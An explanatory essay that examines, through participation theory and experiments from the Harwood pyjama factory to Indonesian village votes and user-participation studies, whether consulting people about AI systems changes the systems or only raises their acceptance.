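# Does involving affected people in AI rollout improve outcomes or only manufacture consent?

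## What counts as involving people, and what would it mean to manufacture their consent?

Organisations introducing artificial intelligence often ask the people it will affect for their views. An employer may hold staff meetings about a program that draws up shifts. A government may invite comments on an algorithm that picks benefit claims for investigation, and an AI company may poll the public about how its chatbot should behave. Supporters expect this to produce better systems because affected people know things that designers do not. Critics suspect that the organisations mainly want to reduce opposition.

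Both can be right about the same exercise, since a consultation can change both the system and people's acceptance of it. Changes to the system include what the software does, whom it covers and whether the organisation uses it at all. Acceptance means people's willingness to use the system, tolerate it or at least not oppose it. Either can change without the other, as when staff still hate a scheduling program after it improves or come to like one that hasn't changed.

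### From being told to holding a veto

The word "participation" is too broad to be useful without a definition. Carpentier (2016), in *Beyond the Ladder of Participation*, distinguishes a sociological use, in which anyone who takes part in a social process participates (even by visiting a museum), from a political use, which covers only arrangements that make power over a decision more equal. A workable definition for AI falls between the two and counts any arrangement by which people affected by a decision take part in making it, from being asked for their views to holding a veto. Having one's clicks used to train a model, or getting an email announcing a new system, does not count as participation in this sense.

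That email is an example of informing, which gives people knowledge but no way to respond. In consultation, the organiser asks for people's views but still makes the decision. When people share a decision, the organiser has to reach agreement with them before settling it. A veto alone lets its holder stop a proposal but not replace it with a better one. Voice, the chance to state one's view to whoever decides, starts with consultation and doesn't guarantee anything about the result.

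The best-known attempt to rank such arrangements comes from American urban policy. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) drew on federal anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes, including Model Cities, where she had been chief adviser on citizen participation. She ranked eight kinds of involvement by how much power residents held over the result. She called the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, non-participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because residents may be heard but nobody has to act on what they say. In placation, a few residents get seats on a board, but the other members can outvote them. The sixth rung, partnership, is the first where residents gain power, which they do through negotiation. The seventh is delegated power, where residents hold most of the seats or a veto, and the eighth is citizen control,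 where they run the programme.

Arnstein described an example of manipulation that she called almost typical. Officials ask a neighbourhood group to sign a proposal for a centre that will house doctors, welfare workers and employment specialists. The officials do not tell them that the centre, which will cost $2 million a year, will only refer residents to the same queues at the same agencies across town. The signers proudly tell their neighbours that they took part, and do not find out what they signed until after the opening ceremony.

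Residents of Philadelphia had to force the city into partnership. The city called a hasty meeting, presented its finished Model Cities application of more than 400 pages, and asked community leaders to endorse it. Their spokesman threatened a protest unless they got a couple of weeks to read it. At the next meeting the residents presented a substitute section that turned their advisory role into shared power, and the city sent it to Washington word for word. Their organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for leaders and staff of its own. It also got a kind of veto, because no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had settled their differences, although federal law left the final decision to the council.

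Arnstein meant the ladder to provoke, and she listed several of its faults. She acknowledged that neither residents nor officials form a single bloc, and that describing real programmes might take 150 rungs. She also noted that hiring local people can belong on any rung, since a programme may do it to buy off critics or because it needs the skills of those it hires. Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, says Arnstein views participation "with an activist's eye", as an insurgency against government power.

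A more important limit for judging AI projects is that the ladder ranks how much power people hold, not how much difference they make. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices to local shopkeepers needed consumer education. Residents answered that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. This was only consultation, the fourth rung, but it replaced one programme with another. Residents with more power sometimes made less difference. An outside evaluation that Arnstein quotes found that where residents were responsible for drawing up plans, they had so little time and independent expertise that they could produce only very traditional ones.

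The political theorist Carole Pateman (1970) distinguished kinds of participation in the workplace. She complained that writers on management often used "participation" to mean persuading employees to accept what managers had already decided. Following the political scientist Sidney Verba, she called this pseudo participation. A supervisor lets the group discuss a decision so that its members feel they took part and agree to it. Critics have made much the same charge against the Harwood factory experiment, a famous study of worker participation.

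In partial participation, workers and managers influence each other, but "the final power to decide rests with one party only", as quoted by Carpentier. Full participation requires every member of the deciding body to have "equal power to determine the outcome of decisions". Pateman's examples were groups of miners and car workers who organised their own work with almost no supervision.

| Arrangement | What affected people can do | Arnstein's rung | Pateman's category |
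|---|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn what the organiser has decided | Informing | Not participation |
| Being consulted | State views, after which the organiser decides | Consultation or placation | Partial if the decision is open, pseudo if it is not |
| Sharing the decision | Negotiate terms that bind the organiser | Partnership | Full only if every member has equal power |
| Holding a veto | Block a proposal | Partnership or delegated power | No exact fit, since neither side can decide alone |

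Most consultations about AI fall in the second row, where partial and pseudo participation are hard to tell apart from outside because the meetings and comment forms look the same in both. Pateman granted in a footnote that it might be difficult to decide which of the two had taken place in a particular case. The difference is whether the decision was still open. If the organiser has already fixed it, or does not intend to change it, the exercise is consultation theatre.

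### Where the suspicion comes from

The phrase "manufacture of consent" goes back to the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who was writing about news and propaganda in *Public Opinion* (1922). He argued that most people could not observe the affairs that governments dealt with, so whoever shaped their picture of those affairs could shape their agreement. Lippmann wrote that this had become "a self-conscious art and a regular organ of popular government", a passage that the linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky quotes in ZNet's *Force and Opinion*. Chomsky reads it as a recommendation. Others read Lippmann as a critic of propaganda whose argument Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, inverted a year later. Both readings concern persuading the public without consulting it.

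The sociologist Philip Selznick examined participation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. This New Deal agency built dams, promoted new farming methods and publicly emphasised its work through local institutions. Selznick found what he called co-optation, in which an organisation takes outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to itself. In formal co-optation, the outsiders get titles and administrative chores but no power. In informal co-optation, they already have power and the organisation gives way to them, usually without saying so.

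The Authority's farm programme shows how much informal co-optation can change an organisation. The Authority handed much of the work to the agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau, who spoke mainly for better-off farmers. These partners then shifted the Authority's own policy, so that it opposed other New Deal agencies and public ownership of land around the reservoirs. Co-optation won the Authority support, but the resulting changes benefited people who already had plenty of influence.

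The sociologist Michael Burawoy's *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) gave a phrase close to Lippmann's another meaning. Burawoy worked for about ten months as a machine operator in an engine plant near Chicago. Operators there earned a bonus for output above a set rate, and they made a game of chasing it, with tricks, reputations and an unwritten limit on output. By playing, they came to accept the game's rules. Nobody deceived them into it. Their choices were real, if small, and they knew what the bonus was worth. Burawoy thought the game obscured how much of the value of their work went to the company, but no manager had staged a consultation and lied about its effect. Software can have the same effect when, for example, warehouse workers spend the day learning to beat an algorithm's targets and so have less reason to ask who set them.

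The usual charge in machine learning is participation washing, which means presenting a product or policy as shaped by affected people when they had little or no influence on it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned the field against it in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, and later writers cite them for the term. A fuller version under the same title (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) describes the impulse as a familiar one. Its examples include development agencies whose work with local communities rests on manufactured consent, and planners whose stakeholder meetings lend legitimacy to unjust designs.

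Sloane and colleagues also count unrecognized work as participation, such as labeling images, solving the puzzles that websites use to tell humans from bots, and correcting a model's mistakes. They call this "participation as work" and ask for consent and compensation, since people often do it without pay and with no power over the terms. They say consultation is usually short and can become a performance, particularly where a city requires workshops before it will grant a permit. They contrast both with "participation as justice", a long partnership with the people a system may harm, and doubt that a company selling machine learning products can manage it.

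These are different accusations. Selznick's outsiders could end up with real power, and Burawoy's operators understood what they were choosing. Washing is a claim that an organisation makes to an audience, such as customers or regulators. A company can wash a product even when the people it consulted know that nothing came of their advice.

In the narrower sense that fits a consultation about AI, manufactured consent is acceptance produced by a participation process that had no influence but led people to think it had. If staff accept an unchanged system because someone explained it properly and answered their questions, and they don't believe the process influenced it, their consent was not manufactured.

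### Did the system change, and did acceptance?

In another of Arnstein's cases, officials in Providence, Rhode Island, proposed four playgrounds for the white half of a neighbourhood and two for the black half. When black representatives objected, an official replied with a long technical explanation of costs per square foot. Most of the residents plainly did not follow it, but they endorsed the proposal unchanged. Federal observers at the meeting could see that a fairer split was affordable.

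In New Haven, Connecticut, the director of the local anti-poverty agency told 300 mostly hostile residents that their presence was "participation in planning", and asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic. One observer compared the vote to asking who favours motherhood. The meeting made people angrier, and they then demanded control of the programme.

Crossing the two questions gives a grid with four cells.

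| | Acceptance rose | Acceptance did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **The system changed** | Denver: planners dropped their programme for one that residents wanted, and both sides agreed on it | Philadelphia: residents rewrote the terms, but only by threatening to oppose the plan |
| **The system did not change** | Providence: residents endorsed a plan that they had just criticised | New Haven: a staged vote deepened mistrust |

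Manufactured consent belongs in the lower left cell, but so do other cases. The residents of Providence gave in because an expert wore them down, and they can hardly have believed that they had influenced him. A rise in acceptance is also not suspicious in itself. Pateman's *Participation and Democratic Theory* sets out a theory in which people share power equally, and one of its hypotheses is that participation "aids the acceptance of collective decisions". Cases can also move between cells, as happened when the people who signed for the referral centre stopped being content once it opened.

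### Changed compared with what?

Both questions in the grid are implicitly about what happened because of the process. Influence is the difference between what the organiser decided and what it would have decided without participants' input. A list of changes made after a consultation cannot establish influence, because the changes might have happened anyway. Suppliers constantly update software, laws change, budgets run out, and organisers can grant requests for things they had already scheduled without changing their plans.

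The list can also miss influence. Pateman describes managers who never consider a wage cut because they know the union would fight it. The union has influenced the decision although no participation has taken place. A works council, the body that employees in some countries elect to represent them, could affect an AI rollout in the same way. If the firm never proposes the most intrusive monitoring because it expects a refusal, the council's minutes will not record this influence.

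So the evidence has to come from outside the organiser's record of accepted suggestions. A dated plan from before the consultation is useful, a comparison with similar sites that got the same system without consultation is better, and choosing at random which sites consult is best. Judging acceptance requires a comparison just as much, because people get used to new software whether or not anyone asks them about it.

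### Better for whom?

A change that participants demonstrably caused may still make things worse, or help somebody else instead. The organisation cares about cost, speed, errors and staff turnover. Its workers care about pay, hours, strain and autonomy. The people the system decides about care whether they get the benefit, loan or hospital bed, and whether they can get a wrong decision corrected.

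Cornwall (2008), in *Unpacking 'participation'*, urges closer attention to who is participating, in what, and for whose benefit. The people who participate may not be the people who benefit. For example, caseworkers who help design a child welfare algorithm may get a screen that is quicker to use, which does nothing for the parents the algorithm scores.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) covers people who influence AI systems and are affected by them but have no direct contract with one. Its examples include the Hollywood writers who went on strike partly over AI and the Reddit moderators who made more than 8,000 forums private in protest at the company's data deals. Drawing on interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, the paper proposes three levels of involvement, from lowest to highest: being informed, consenting, and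 having agency, which is the capacity to shape outcomes. People can therefore be informed and consent without having any effect on the outcome.

### A hypothetical scheduling tool

In a hypothetical case, a hospital introduces software to schedule its nurses' shifts and consults the nurses during the trial period. They make 30 requests. Management adopts 3 of them, including 2 that the supplier had already planned. Over the same period, the share of nurses who approve of the software rises from 40% to 65%.

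The 30 requests are evidence that nurses had a way to give input and used it, but not that anyone with authority read the requests. The count also depends on how the hospital asked, because a form with ten blank boxes will collect more requests than a form with one.

A hospital that adopts 3 of 30 requests has an uptake rate of 10%, and it would probably publish that figure. But the rate counts every request equally, whether it is for a longer minimum rest between shifts or a new colour for the calendar. A hospital can therefore have a low rate despite making a large concession, or a high rate from adopting only trivial requests.

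Excluding the 2 planned changes leaves 1 in 30, or about 3%, as the best estimate of what the requests achieved. That estimate is less reliable if management produces an undated plan only afterwards, because it could easily claim that it was going to make those changes anyway. The requests may also have saved a planned feature that the supplier was about to drop, and the remaining change might have arrived with the next update without them. The true number for these three changes is therefore between 0 and 3, and a dated plan makes 1 more believable than the others.

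Approval also rose by 25 percentage points, but part of that rise could come from a change in who answered the survey. If 100 nurses answered the first survey, 40 of them would have approved. If 38 of the 60 critics then left or ignored the second survey, 40 of the remaining 62 would approve, which is about 65%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Suppose instead that the same nurses answered both times, and that two similar hospitals, also starting from 40%, installed the same tool without consulting anyone. One made all three changes and ended at 55%. The other made only the two planned changes and ended at 52%, which is the best guess at where the original hospital would have ended without a consultation. The consultation then accounts for 13 points of the original 25-point rise (65 minus 52). Of these, 3 came from the one extra change to the software (55 minus 52) and 10 from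 the experience of being asked (65 minus 55). The other 12 points would have come anyway. This assumes that the hospitals are alike, and that an improvement pleases people equally whether or not they asked for it, which is doubtful.

The hospital belongs in the upper left cell of the grid, where the system changed and acceptance rose, although most of the gain from the consultation did not come from the change. Whether the hospital gained the 10 points honestly depends on how many nurses believe their requests altered the tool, and by how much. The hospital has not measured this. If posters say "you asked, we listened" above all three changes, the hospital is claiming credit for listening on two that the nurses did not cause. It has misled nobody if approval stays at 65% after it tells the nurses plainly that one request made a difference.

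None of these figures describes the shifts themselves. If the request the nurses really won was a minimum of eleven hours between shifts, they would sleep more. The hospital might spend more on agency staff, and patients might benefit from more alert nurses or suffer from having fewer nurses at night. Measuring these effects would require records of rest, overtime and patient care, which the approval survey doesn't include.

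## Does being consulted make people accept a change that stays the same?

The hypothetical hospital had to guess from two similar hospitals how much of its nurses' approval came from being asked. An experiment can measure this more directly by giving some people a say and others none while keeping the decision the same. Keeping the decision the same is hard, and the most famous experiment on the subject, at an American pyjama factory in the 1940s, did not really do it.

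### The Harwood pyjama factory

The Harwood company opened a factory in Marion, Virginia, in 1939 and staffed it with women who had no factory experience. Its owner, Alfred Marrow, had studied under the psychologist Kurt Lewin, and Lewin's students did research there. When managers moved operators to new tasks, output fell and people quit. In 1947 the personnel manager, Lester Coch, and one of Lewin's former doctoral students, John French, compared several ways of introducing such a change. Their article, *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948), became one of the most cited in management research.

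Managers modified the jobs of four groups and set each a new piece rate, the sum a worker earns per unit. Desmond and Wilson (2018), in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change*, describe how each group learned about the change. With the control group of 18 hand pressers, managers followed the factory's usual practice of calling workers in, telling them that competition made the change necessary, and taking questions. A group of 13 pyjama folders heard a fuller explanation and picked representatives to help design the new job and set the rate. In the other two groups, of eight and seven workers, everyone helped with both tasks.

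| Group | Part in the change | Output afterwards | Quits in the first 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 pressers | Heard the reasons and could ask questions | Fell from about 60 units an hour to about 50 and stayed there | 3 |
| 13 folders | Acted through representatives | Back to about 60 within two weeks | 0 |
| Groups of 8 and 7 | All took part | Back to the old level within days, then about 15% above it | 0 |

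Coch and French then tried full participation on the pressers. They had scattered the control group around the factory after 32 days. Two and a half months later they brought the remaining 13 members back together for a different pressing job of comparable difficulty, and this time all of them took part. The group quickly reached the efficiency that managers wanted. This is better evidence than the comparison between groups, because the same people reacted differently the second time. But they had also been through one change already, and their union had just helped settle a dispute about their seniority.

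The numbers are small, with three of the 18 pressers quitting and none of the 28 other workers. If the three quits had been spread among the 46 workers by chance, all three would have been pressers about 5% of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the workers as independent, when the members of a group worked together and influenced one another. The pressers were also the only control group, so anything unusual about them would look like an effect of not taking part.

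The pressers were also an unusual group. Desmond and Wilson point out that Lewin had singled them out as a group that held its output down to 50 units a day and turned on a member who produced more. After the group broke up, that worker reached 92 units a day.

*The Coch and French Study* (Bartlem and Locke, 1981) lists further differences between the pressers and the groups that took part. Those groups got a more convincing explanation of why costs had to fall. They also differed in training, size, and the time studies used to set piece rates. Any of these differences could have raised output even if nobody felt consulted.

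Managers illustrated their explanation by showing the participating groups two pyjama garments and telling them that the one made in 1946 had sold for twice the price of an identical one made in 1947. Desmond and Wilson doubt that a union official would have accepted this claim, because consumer prices in the United States rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947. The claim could still be true, since pyjama prices may have fallen while prices overall rose. But the workers had no independent way to check it, so they may have accepted the change partly because of a selective account of the market.

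French tried again with two colleagues in a Norwegian footwear factory, and the results were much weaker. *An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory* (French, Israel and Ås, 1960) found no difference in production between the groups that had a say and those that did not. Attitudes improved somewhat, mainly among workers who thought it proper to have that kind of say. One possible reason is that the Norwegian workers made decisions about matters that had less to do with output than job design and piece rates do.

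An earlier result at Harwood had not held up well either. Alex Bavelas, another of Lewin's students, let small groups of operators set their own production targets, and Lewin announced a substantial and permanent increase in output. By February 1944, Lewin was reporting that production at the factory had fallen quite steeply. When French repeated the experiments, he got "very different" results, which he attributed to the difficulty of learning a democratic style of leadership. He may have been right, but the same explanation could be used to explain away almost any failure of the theory.

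### What the Harwood workers could decide

Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen (2017), in *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research*, object that management had set the goal, higher efficiency, before anyone met, and that the workers discussed only the means. They found no sign that anyone asked the workers whether they wanted to be in the experiments or what goal they would have chosen. French was open about this, writing that a psychologist in a factory must work "explicitly within the framework of the major goals of management".

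A committee of managers and workers at the factory had similar limits. Top management first rejected the committee for fear of encouraging a union, then agreed on condition that it not deal with wages or hours. When the workers' representatives asked for a minute of silent prayer each day for people serving in the war, management disliked losing the working time and settled on five minutes once a week. The committee later advised on wages, overtime and holidays, though.

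At the end of 1946, before the 1947 experiment, the workers' union, the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union, won the right to negotiate piece rates. William Gomberg, who ran its engineering section, later wrote that the union had not known about the experiment. Marrow thought this improbable but agreed that nobody had announced the experiment. The pressers filed grievances over their new rate, and around the same time some employees walked out. Gomberg linked the walkout to the rate dispute, while Marrow called it a protest against a local union official. If Gomberg was right, Coch and French missed some of the conflict over the change by counting only output and quits.

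Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen also doubt those measures. They suggest that workers may have voiced less hostility because they suspected the researchers of reporting to management, and may have stayed because there were few other jobs nearby. The second explanation seems weaker to me, because all four groups faced the same local job market and only the pressers lost members.

Pateman's label of pseudo participation fits Harwood only in part, because workers who help to set their own piece rate influence something that matters to them, even if they cannot question the goal. That influence makes Harwood a weaker test of whether consultation alone leads people to accept a change. The groups that took part may have ended up with better working methods or a fairer rate than the pressers did, in which case they were not accepting the same change. The pressers may have objected to the new rate itself.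 Burnes (2015), in *Understanding Resistance to Change*, similarly defends Coch and French for tracing resistance to the context of a change rather than to the workers' personalities.

### Experiments that keep the decision nearly fixed

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, came closest to testing consultation that leaves the decision unchanged. They gave 179 undergraduates a task and a production goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could do so only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who had no say.

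Students who spoke too late to influence the goal, or to hope they could, still thought the procedure fairer than students who did not speak at all. So people do value being heard for its own sake, at least during an hour-long laboratory session, though they valued it more when it might have changed the goal. Students who thought the procedure fairer were also more willing to accept the goal, but the goal did not affect their pay or hours, and they could forget about it when they left.

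In *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice*, Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2022) studied workers in Indian garment factories who had just received a pay rise that disappointed many of them. The researchers invited a random selection of these workers to fill in an anonymous survey about their jobs, their supervisors and their satisfaction. The survey didn't change anyone's pay, but the invited workers were less likely to quit or miss work afterwards, and the effect was largest among those most disappointed by the rise.

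This is good evidence because quitting is a serious step that workers don't take to please a researcher. It doesn't show why they stayed. Some may have felt better for having complained. Others may have taken the survey as a sign that management would soon fix something. An employer cannot rely on that hope indefinitely, so the effect of one unexpected survey after a bad pay rise may not hold for a fifth annual survey that leads to nothing.

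In the first study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), 288 people forecast how well school students had done on a standardised test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could rely on a statistical model or on their own judgement, and they knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points.

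A later study in the same paper varied how far people could adjust the model's forecasts. They were about as willing to use the model when the limit was 2 points as when it was 10, although 2 points is tiny compared with the model's average error of 17.5. They seem to have wanted some control, but hardly cared how much. People who used the model also did better, because it forecast more accurately than they did. The system was not strictly unchanged, since each user could alter its output, but the alterations were so small that they can hardly explain such a large rise in use.

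### A vote in 49 Indonesian villages

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) reports the largest of these experiments. It studied an Indonesian programme, funded by a World Bank loan, in which each village proposes two small infrastructure projects a year, such as roads or wells. The village as a whole proposes one, and its women propose the other. Olken randomly assigned 49 villages to choose their projects either at the usual meetings or by direct vote. Both groups drew up their lists of options through small gatherings in each hamlet.

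Far more people took part in the votes than in the meetings. According to Olken's 2008 working paper on the same experiment, about 48 people attended a typical meeting, in villages with an average population of 2,200. Most attendees were officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups. The votes drew 807 people on average, over 60% of those eligible. Voters got a ballot paper with a picture of each project, and the project with the most votes won.

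For the general project, the vote made almost no difference to what villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the choices in villages that voted and 61% in villages that decided at meetings. Locations shifted slightly towards smaller but more central hamlets. Voting changed the women's projects more. Where women voted, their projects were more likely to go to poorer hamlets, though the type of project also moved closer to what village leaders preferred.

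Villagers were still much happier where there had been a vote. The share who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, and the share who expected to benefit from it was 18 points higher. When Olken asked whether they would give their labour to build it, 84% said yes in villages that voted, compared with 70% in villages that held meetings.

Some of this could still be due to better projects, so Olken adjusted for the type of project, whether it was in the villager's own hamlet, and whether it was the one they liked best. The table shows the effect of the vote before and after that adjustment. Most answers are scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), but the row on use shows the change in the share of people who said yes.

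| Question | Effect of the vote | Effect after allowing for the project |
|---|---|---|
| Does the project match your wishes? | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| Will it benefit you personally? | 0.126 | 0.085 |
| Will you use it? | 0.106 | 0.081 |
| Was the choice fair? | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| Are you satisfied with the programme? | 0.103 | 0.087 |

The adjustment removes between a sixth and a third of each effect, and some of the remaining estimates are only marginally statistically significant. It may remove too much, because Olken asked villagers which of the listed projects they preferred after the village had chosen, and people may come to prefer whatever won. However, the survey covered only five households per village and ended before construction began, so nobody knows how many of the volunteers showed up to work.

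A vote can also change who owes what to whom, even when the type of project stays the same. One village head had planned to use the meeting to steer the money to a hamlet whose support he needed in the next election. When he learned that there would be a vote, he persuaded a second hamlet to back the same project by promising to lobby for a road there later. Olken looked for such deals across the villages and found more lobbying but no systematic evidence of compensation, so such deals probably do not explain the general rise in satisfaction.

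These villages may not be a good guide for employers. The villagers chose the proposal themselves, although a forum of several villages then decided which proposals got money. They could have picked something different, though they mostly did not, so those who felt that they had decided were right. A company that asks for comments on a scheduling tool it has already bought gives its staff no such choice, even if in both cases the outcome is what it would have been anyway.

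### Why the same decision can feel better

The simplest explanation is that people who take part learn why the organisation wants the change and what the alternatives were, and they may then accept it for good reasons. This probably explains part of the result at Harwood, where the participating groups heard more than the pressers. The Indonesian votes also increased villagers' knowledge of the project. Lind, Kanfer and Earley varied information separately from voice and found that relevant information about the task made the procedure seem fairer too. But the Indian survey collected workers' opinions without explaining the pay rise, so information is a poor explanation of why fewer of them quit.

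Researchers who study fairness at work have mostly debated other explanations. Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) sort these into three models. In the instrumental model, people care about a fair procedure because it gives them some control over what they get. In the relational model, they care because it shows that the group or its leaders respect them. In the moral virtues model, they care about fairness for its own sake, even when they have nothing to gain from it.

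Respect could explain the responses of the students who spoke too late and the garment workers who filled in the survey, since neither group had any control over the decision. It does not explain the responses of the people who adjusted the forecasting model, because nobody was listening to them. A sense of control is a better explanation for that result, and it also explains why the students preferred to speak before the decision. It explains the response to the Indonesian votes less well, because one ballot among 807 gives a villager very little power, although most villagers had no vote at all under the old system.

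*When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) starts from the view that having a voice makes procedures seem fairer, partly because people hope it will get them a better result and partly for reasons unrelated to the result. In two laboratory studies, people's motivation to speak up varied with the characteristics of the authority hearing the complaint. A survey that helps one employer may therefore do little for another whose staff have stopped expecting anything to come of it.

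The Indonesian women's projects offer a rough test of the moral explanation. Only women could vote on them, so men gained neither control nor recognition from the vote. If people valued a more inclusive procedure for its own sake, men should also have judged the women's choice fairer when more women took part. The vote raised women's fairness ratings by 0.070 on a scale from 0 to 1, but men's by only 0.011. The figure for men is imprecise, so a moderate effect is still possible, but the pattern suggests that people appreciated their own part in the decision rather than the inclusiveness of the procedure.

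Lewin also thought that deciding something commits people to it. He attributed this "freezing" effect partly to individuals' tendency to stick to what they have decided and partly to their feeling bound to the group that decided with them. This could apply to Harwood and to the Indonesian votes, but not to the garment workers, who decided nothing. No single explanation covers all the experiments, and there is no particular reason to expect one to.

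The explanations predict different things about what people will accept. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) report that people's satisfaction with a decision depends more on whether the result is fair, while their judgment of the institution behind it depends more on whether the procedure is fair. If so, consulting nurses about a scheduling program without changing it should improve their opinion of the hospital more than their opinion of the program. The Indonesian results only partly fit this prediction. Villagers who voted thought better of the programme, but also of the project itself, and their approval of the village head and the president did not measurably change.

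### When asking makes things worse

Having a say can also make people resent an unfair result more than they would have without one. The psychologist Robert Folger, who studied this with colleagues in experiments in the late 1970s, called it the frustration effect. It is more likely when people learn that others also find the result unfair.

That condition matters in workplaces. The students who spoke too late to change their production goal had little chance to compare notes. Nurses who share a ward would find out within a day or two if everyone had asked for longer rests between shifts and nobody had got them. Laboratory experiments on voice may therefore overstate how well the benefit holds up among colleagues who talk to each other.

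Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) found a similar backlash among people who had not taken part themselves. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* reports their online survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium on minipublics, which are panels of ordinary citizens who discuss an issue and make recommendations to the government. Compared with when politicians decided without a panel, support was higher if the government adopted all of the panel's recommendations and lower if it did not adopt them.

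The respondents were judging a described case, not living with its results, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real governments. Its direction still suggests that consulting people to gain support carries a risk. A panel produces a public list of what it wanted, so if the organiser then does something else, everybody can see the difference, including people who would not otherwise have known there was an alternative.

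These results are consistent with the student experiment. Students who spoke after the goal was settled had no reason to think they could change it, so they had less to be disappointed about. The garment workers had answered questions about their jobs and had not submitted a pay claim for management to refuse. Consultation backfires when people expect influence and then discover they had none, and manufactured consent carries this risk. An employer who says "we have bought this system, but we want to know what worries you about it" raises fewer hopes, so staff have less to be angry about later.

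It is much less clear how long the goodwill lasts. Coch and French counted quits for 40 days, Olken's survey ended before anyone had built anything, and the students took part for only a day. People who work under a scheduling or monitoring system deal with it on every shift, for years, and will keep remembering what they asked for when they run into its faults. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey did use an algorithm, but their participants chose whether to rely on it, and no boss would use it to manage them. Hunton and Beeler's field experiment comes closer to that situation because it compared people who would have to use the software, some with a say that could shape it and others with a say that could not.

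## Does involving future users produce better software?

Researchers in information systems, the field in which Hunton and Beeler published their experiment, have recommended involving users since the late 1970s, for two different reasons. One is that users know things designers don't. A payroll clerk knows which forms tend to arrive incomplete and what to do when someone changes jobs mid-month, and has probably never written any of this down. Designers who learn it early can build a program that fits the work. The other is that people who helped make something feel that it is partly theirs, so they forgive its faults and make the effort to learn it.

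Users who took part should like the system more whether their involvement improved it or only manufactured consent, so a survey of those users can't show which happened. The two explanations differ in their other predictions.

| | If users supply knowledge | If users feel ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the software | Improves, provided designers use what they hear | Need not change |
| Attitudes of users who took part | Improve because the software is better | Improve even if the software is the same |
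| Attitudes of colleagues who did not take part | Improve too | Need not change |
| Input that designers ignore | Achieves nothing | Can still win people over, at least until they find out |

The most practical test of the software is its effect on colleagues who did not take part. If ten clerks advise on a program that 500 will use, the other 490 have no sense of ownership, so any improvement in their work or their opinion of the program probably comes from the program itself. The test is imperfect because the ten may persuade the others to like it. A sense of ownership can also raise productivity without any change in the software, if people who feel responsible for a system use it more carefully.

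### An experiment with 516 clerks

Hunton and Beeler (1997), in *Effects of User Participation in Systems Development*, describe a 19-month study of 516 clerical accounting staff during the development of a new accounting program. Some clerks had no voice, some had voice without influence, and the rest had voice that could affect the result. The study compared the clerks' performance, attitude and "involvement" before and after. In this literature, involvement means how important and personally relevant someone finds the system.

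The clerks with influence gained most on all three measures. Clerks who could speak but not change anything gained more in attitude and involvement than those with no voice, but their performance did not improve significantly more. This is roughly what to expect if both accounts are partly right, with ownership improving attitudes and knowledge improving the work. An employer who cared only about acceptance would be tempted to offer voice without influence, since that was enough to improve attitudes.

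Hunton and Beeler also report that clerks were more eager to help develop the new system if they already felt involved with the existing one and liked it, or if they were confident that they had something to contribute. If a company lets people volunteer, its participants may therefore be happier with the new system even if taking part had no effect on them. Researchers who survey finished projects can easily mistake this for an effect of participation, so an experiment on the question would be especially valuable.

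There is a serious reason not to rely on this study. In 2014 Bentley University concluded that the study's first author, James Hunton, a former accounting professor there, had fabricated data in two other papers and might have destroyed evidence, according to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015). The university could not confidently say which of his other papers used fabricated data. In June 2015 the American Accounting Association announced the retraction of 25 more, partly because his co-authors could not supply the data or confirm that the studies were carried out as described. The association found no evidence that the co-authors had known about the misconduct.

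The experiment with the 516 clerks is not among the 37 retracted papers by Hunton listed in *Detecting Academic Fraud Using Benford Law* (Horton, Krishna Kumar and Wood, 2020), although three of those date from 1996 and 1997. Horton and colleagues examined the first digits of the numbers in Hunton's papers. In many kinds of real data, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and only about 5% with 9, whereas people who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. The retracted papers departed from the expected pattern more than similar papers by other researchers did. The results were mixed for 18 of Hunton's papers that journals had not retracted.

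Neither this evidence nor the absence of a retraction settles whether Hunton invented the clerks' results. *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness* (Hunton and Price, 1997) describes a similar field experiment with 144 data entry clerks, but it can't corroborate those results because it has the same first author. The design is still a good model of what to compare, but the results need confirmation from someone else.

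### What 82 studies, and then 87, found

The gap between attitudes and performance also appears in a much larger body of work. In *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, Jun He and William King (2008) statistically combined the results of 82 empirical studies. They judged the overall benefit of participation to be minimal to moderate, with stronger effects on users' attitudes and behaviour than on productivity. Compared with a similar analysis of participation in management generally, the effects on attitudes were similar, but the effects on productivity were smaller for software.

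An earlier meta-analysis was more favourable to the knowledge account. *The effect of user engagement on system success* (Hwang and Thorn, 1999) combined 25 studies and found that participation had a moderate positive correlation with system quality, use and user satisfaction. A moderate correlation is conventionally about 0.3, which would mean that differences in participation account for about 9% of the variation in quality. Some of that could be because well-run projects both involve their users and produce good software.

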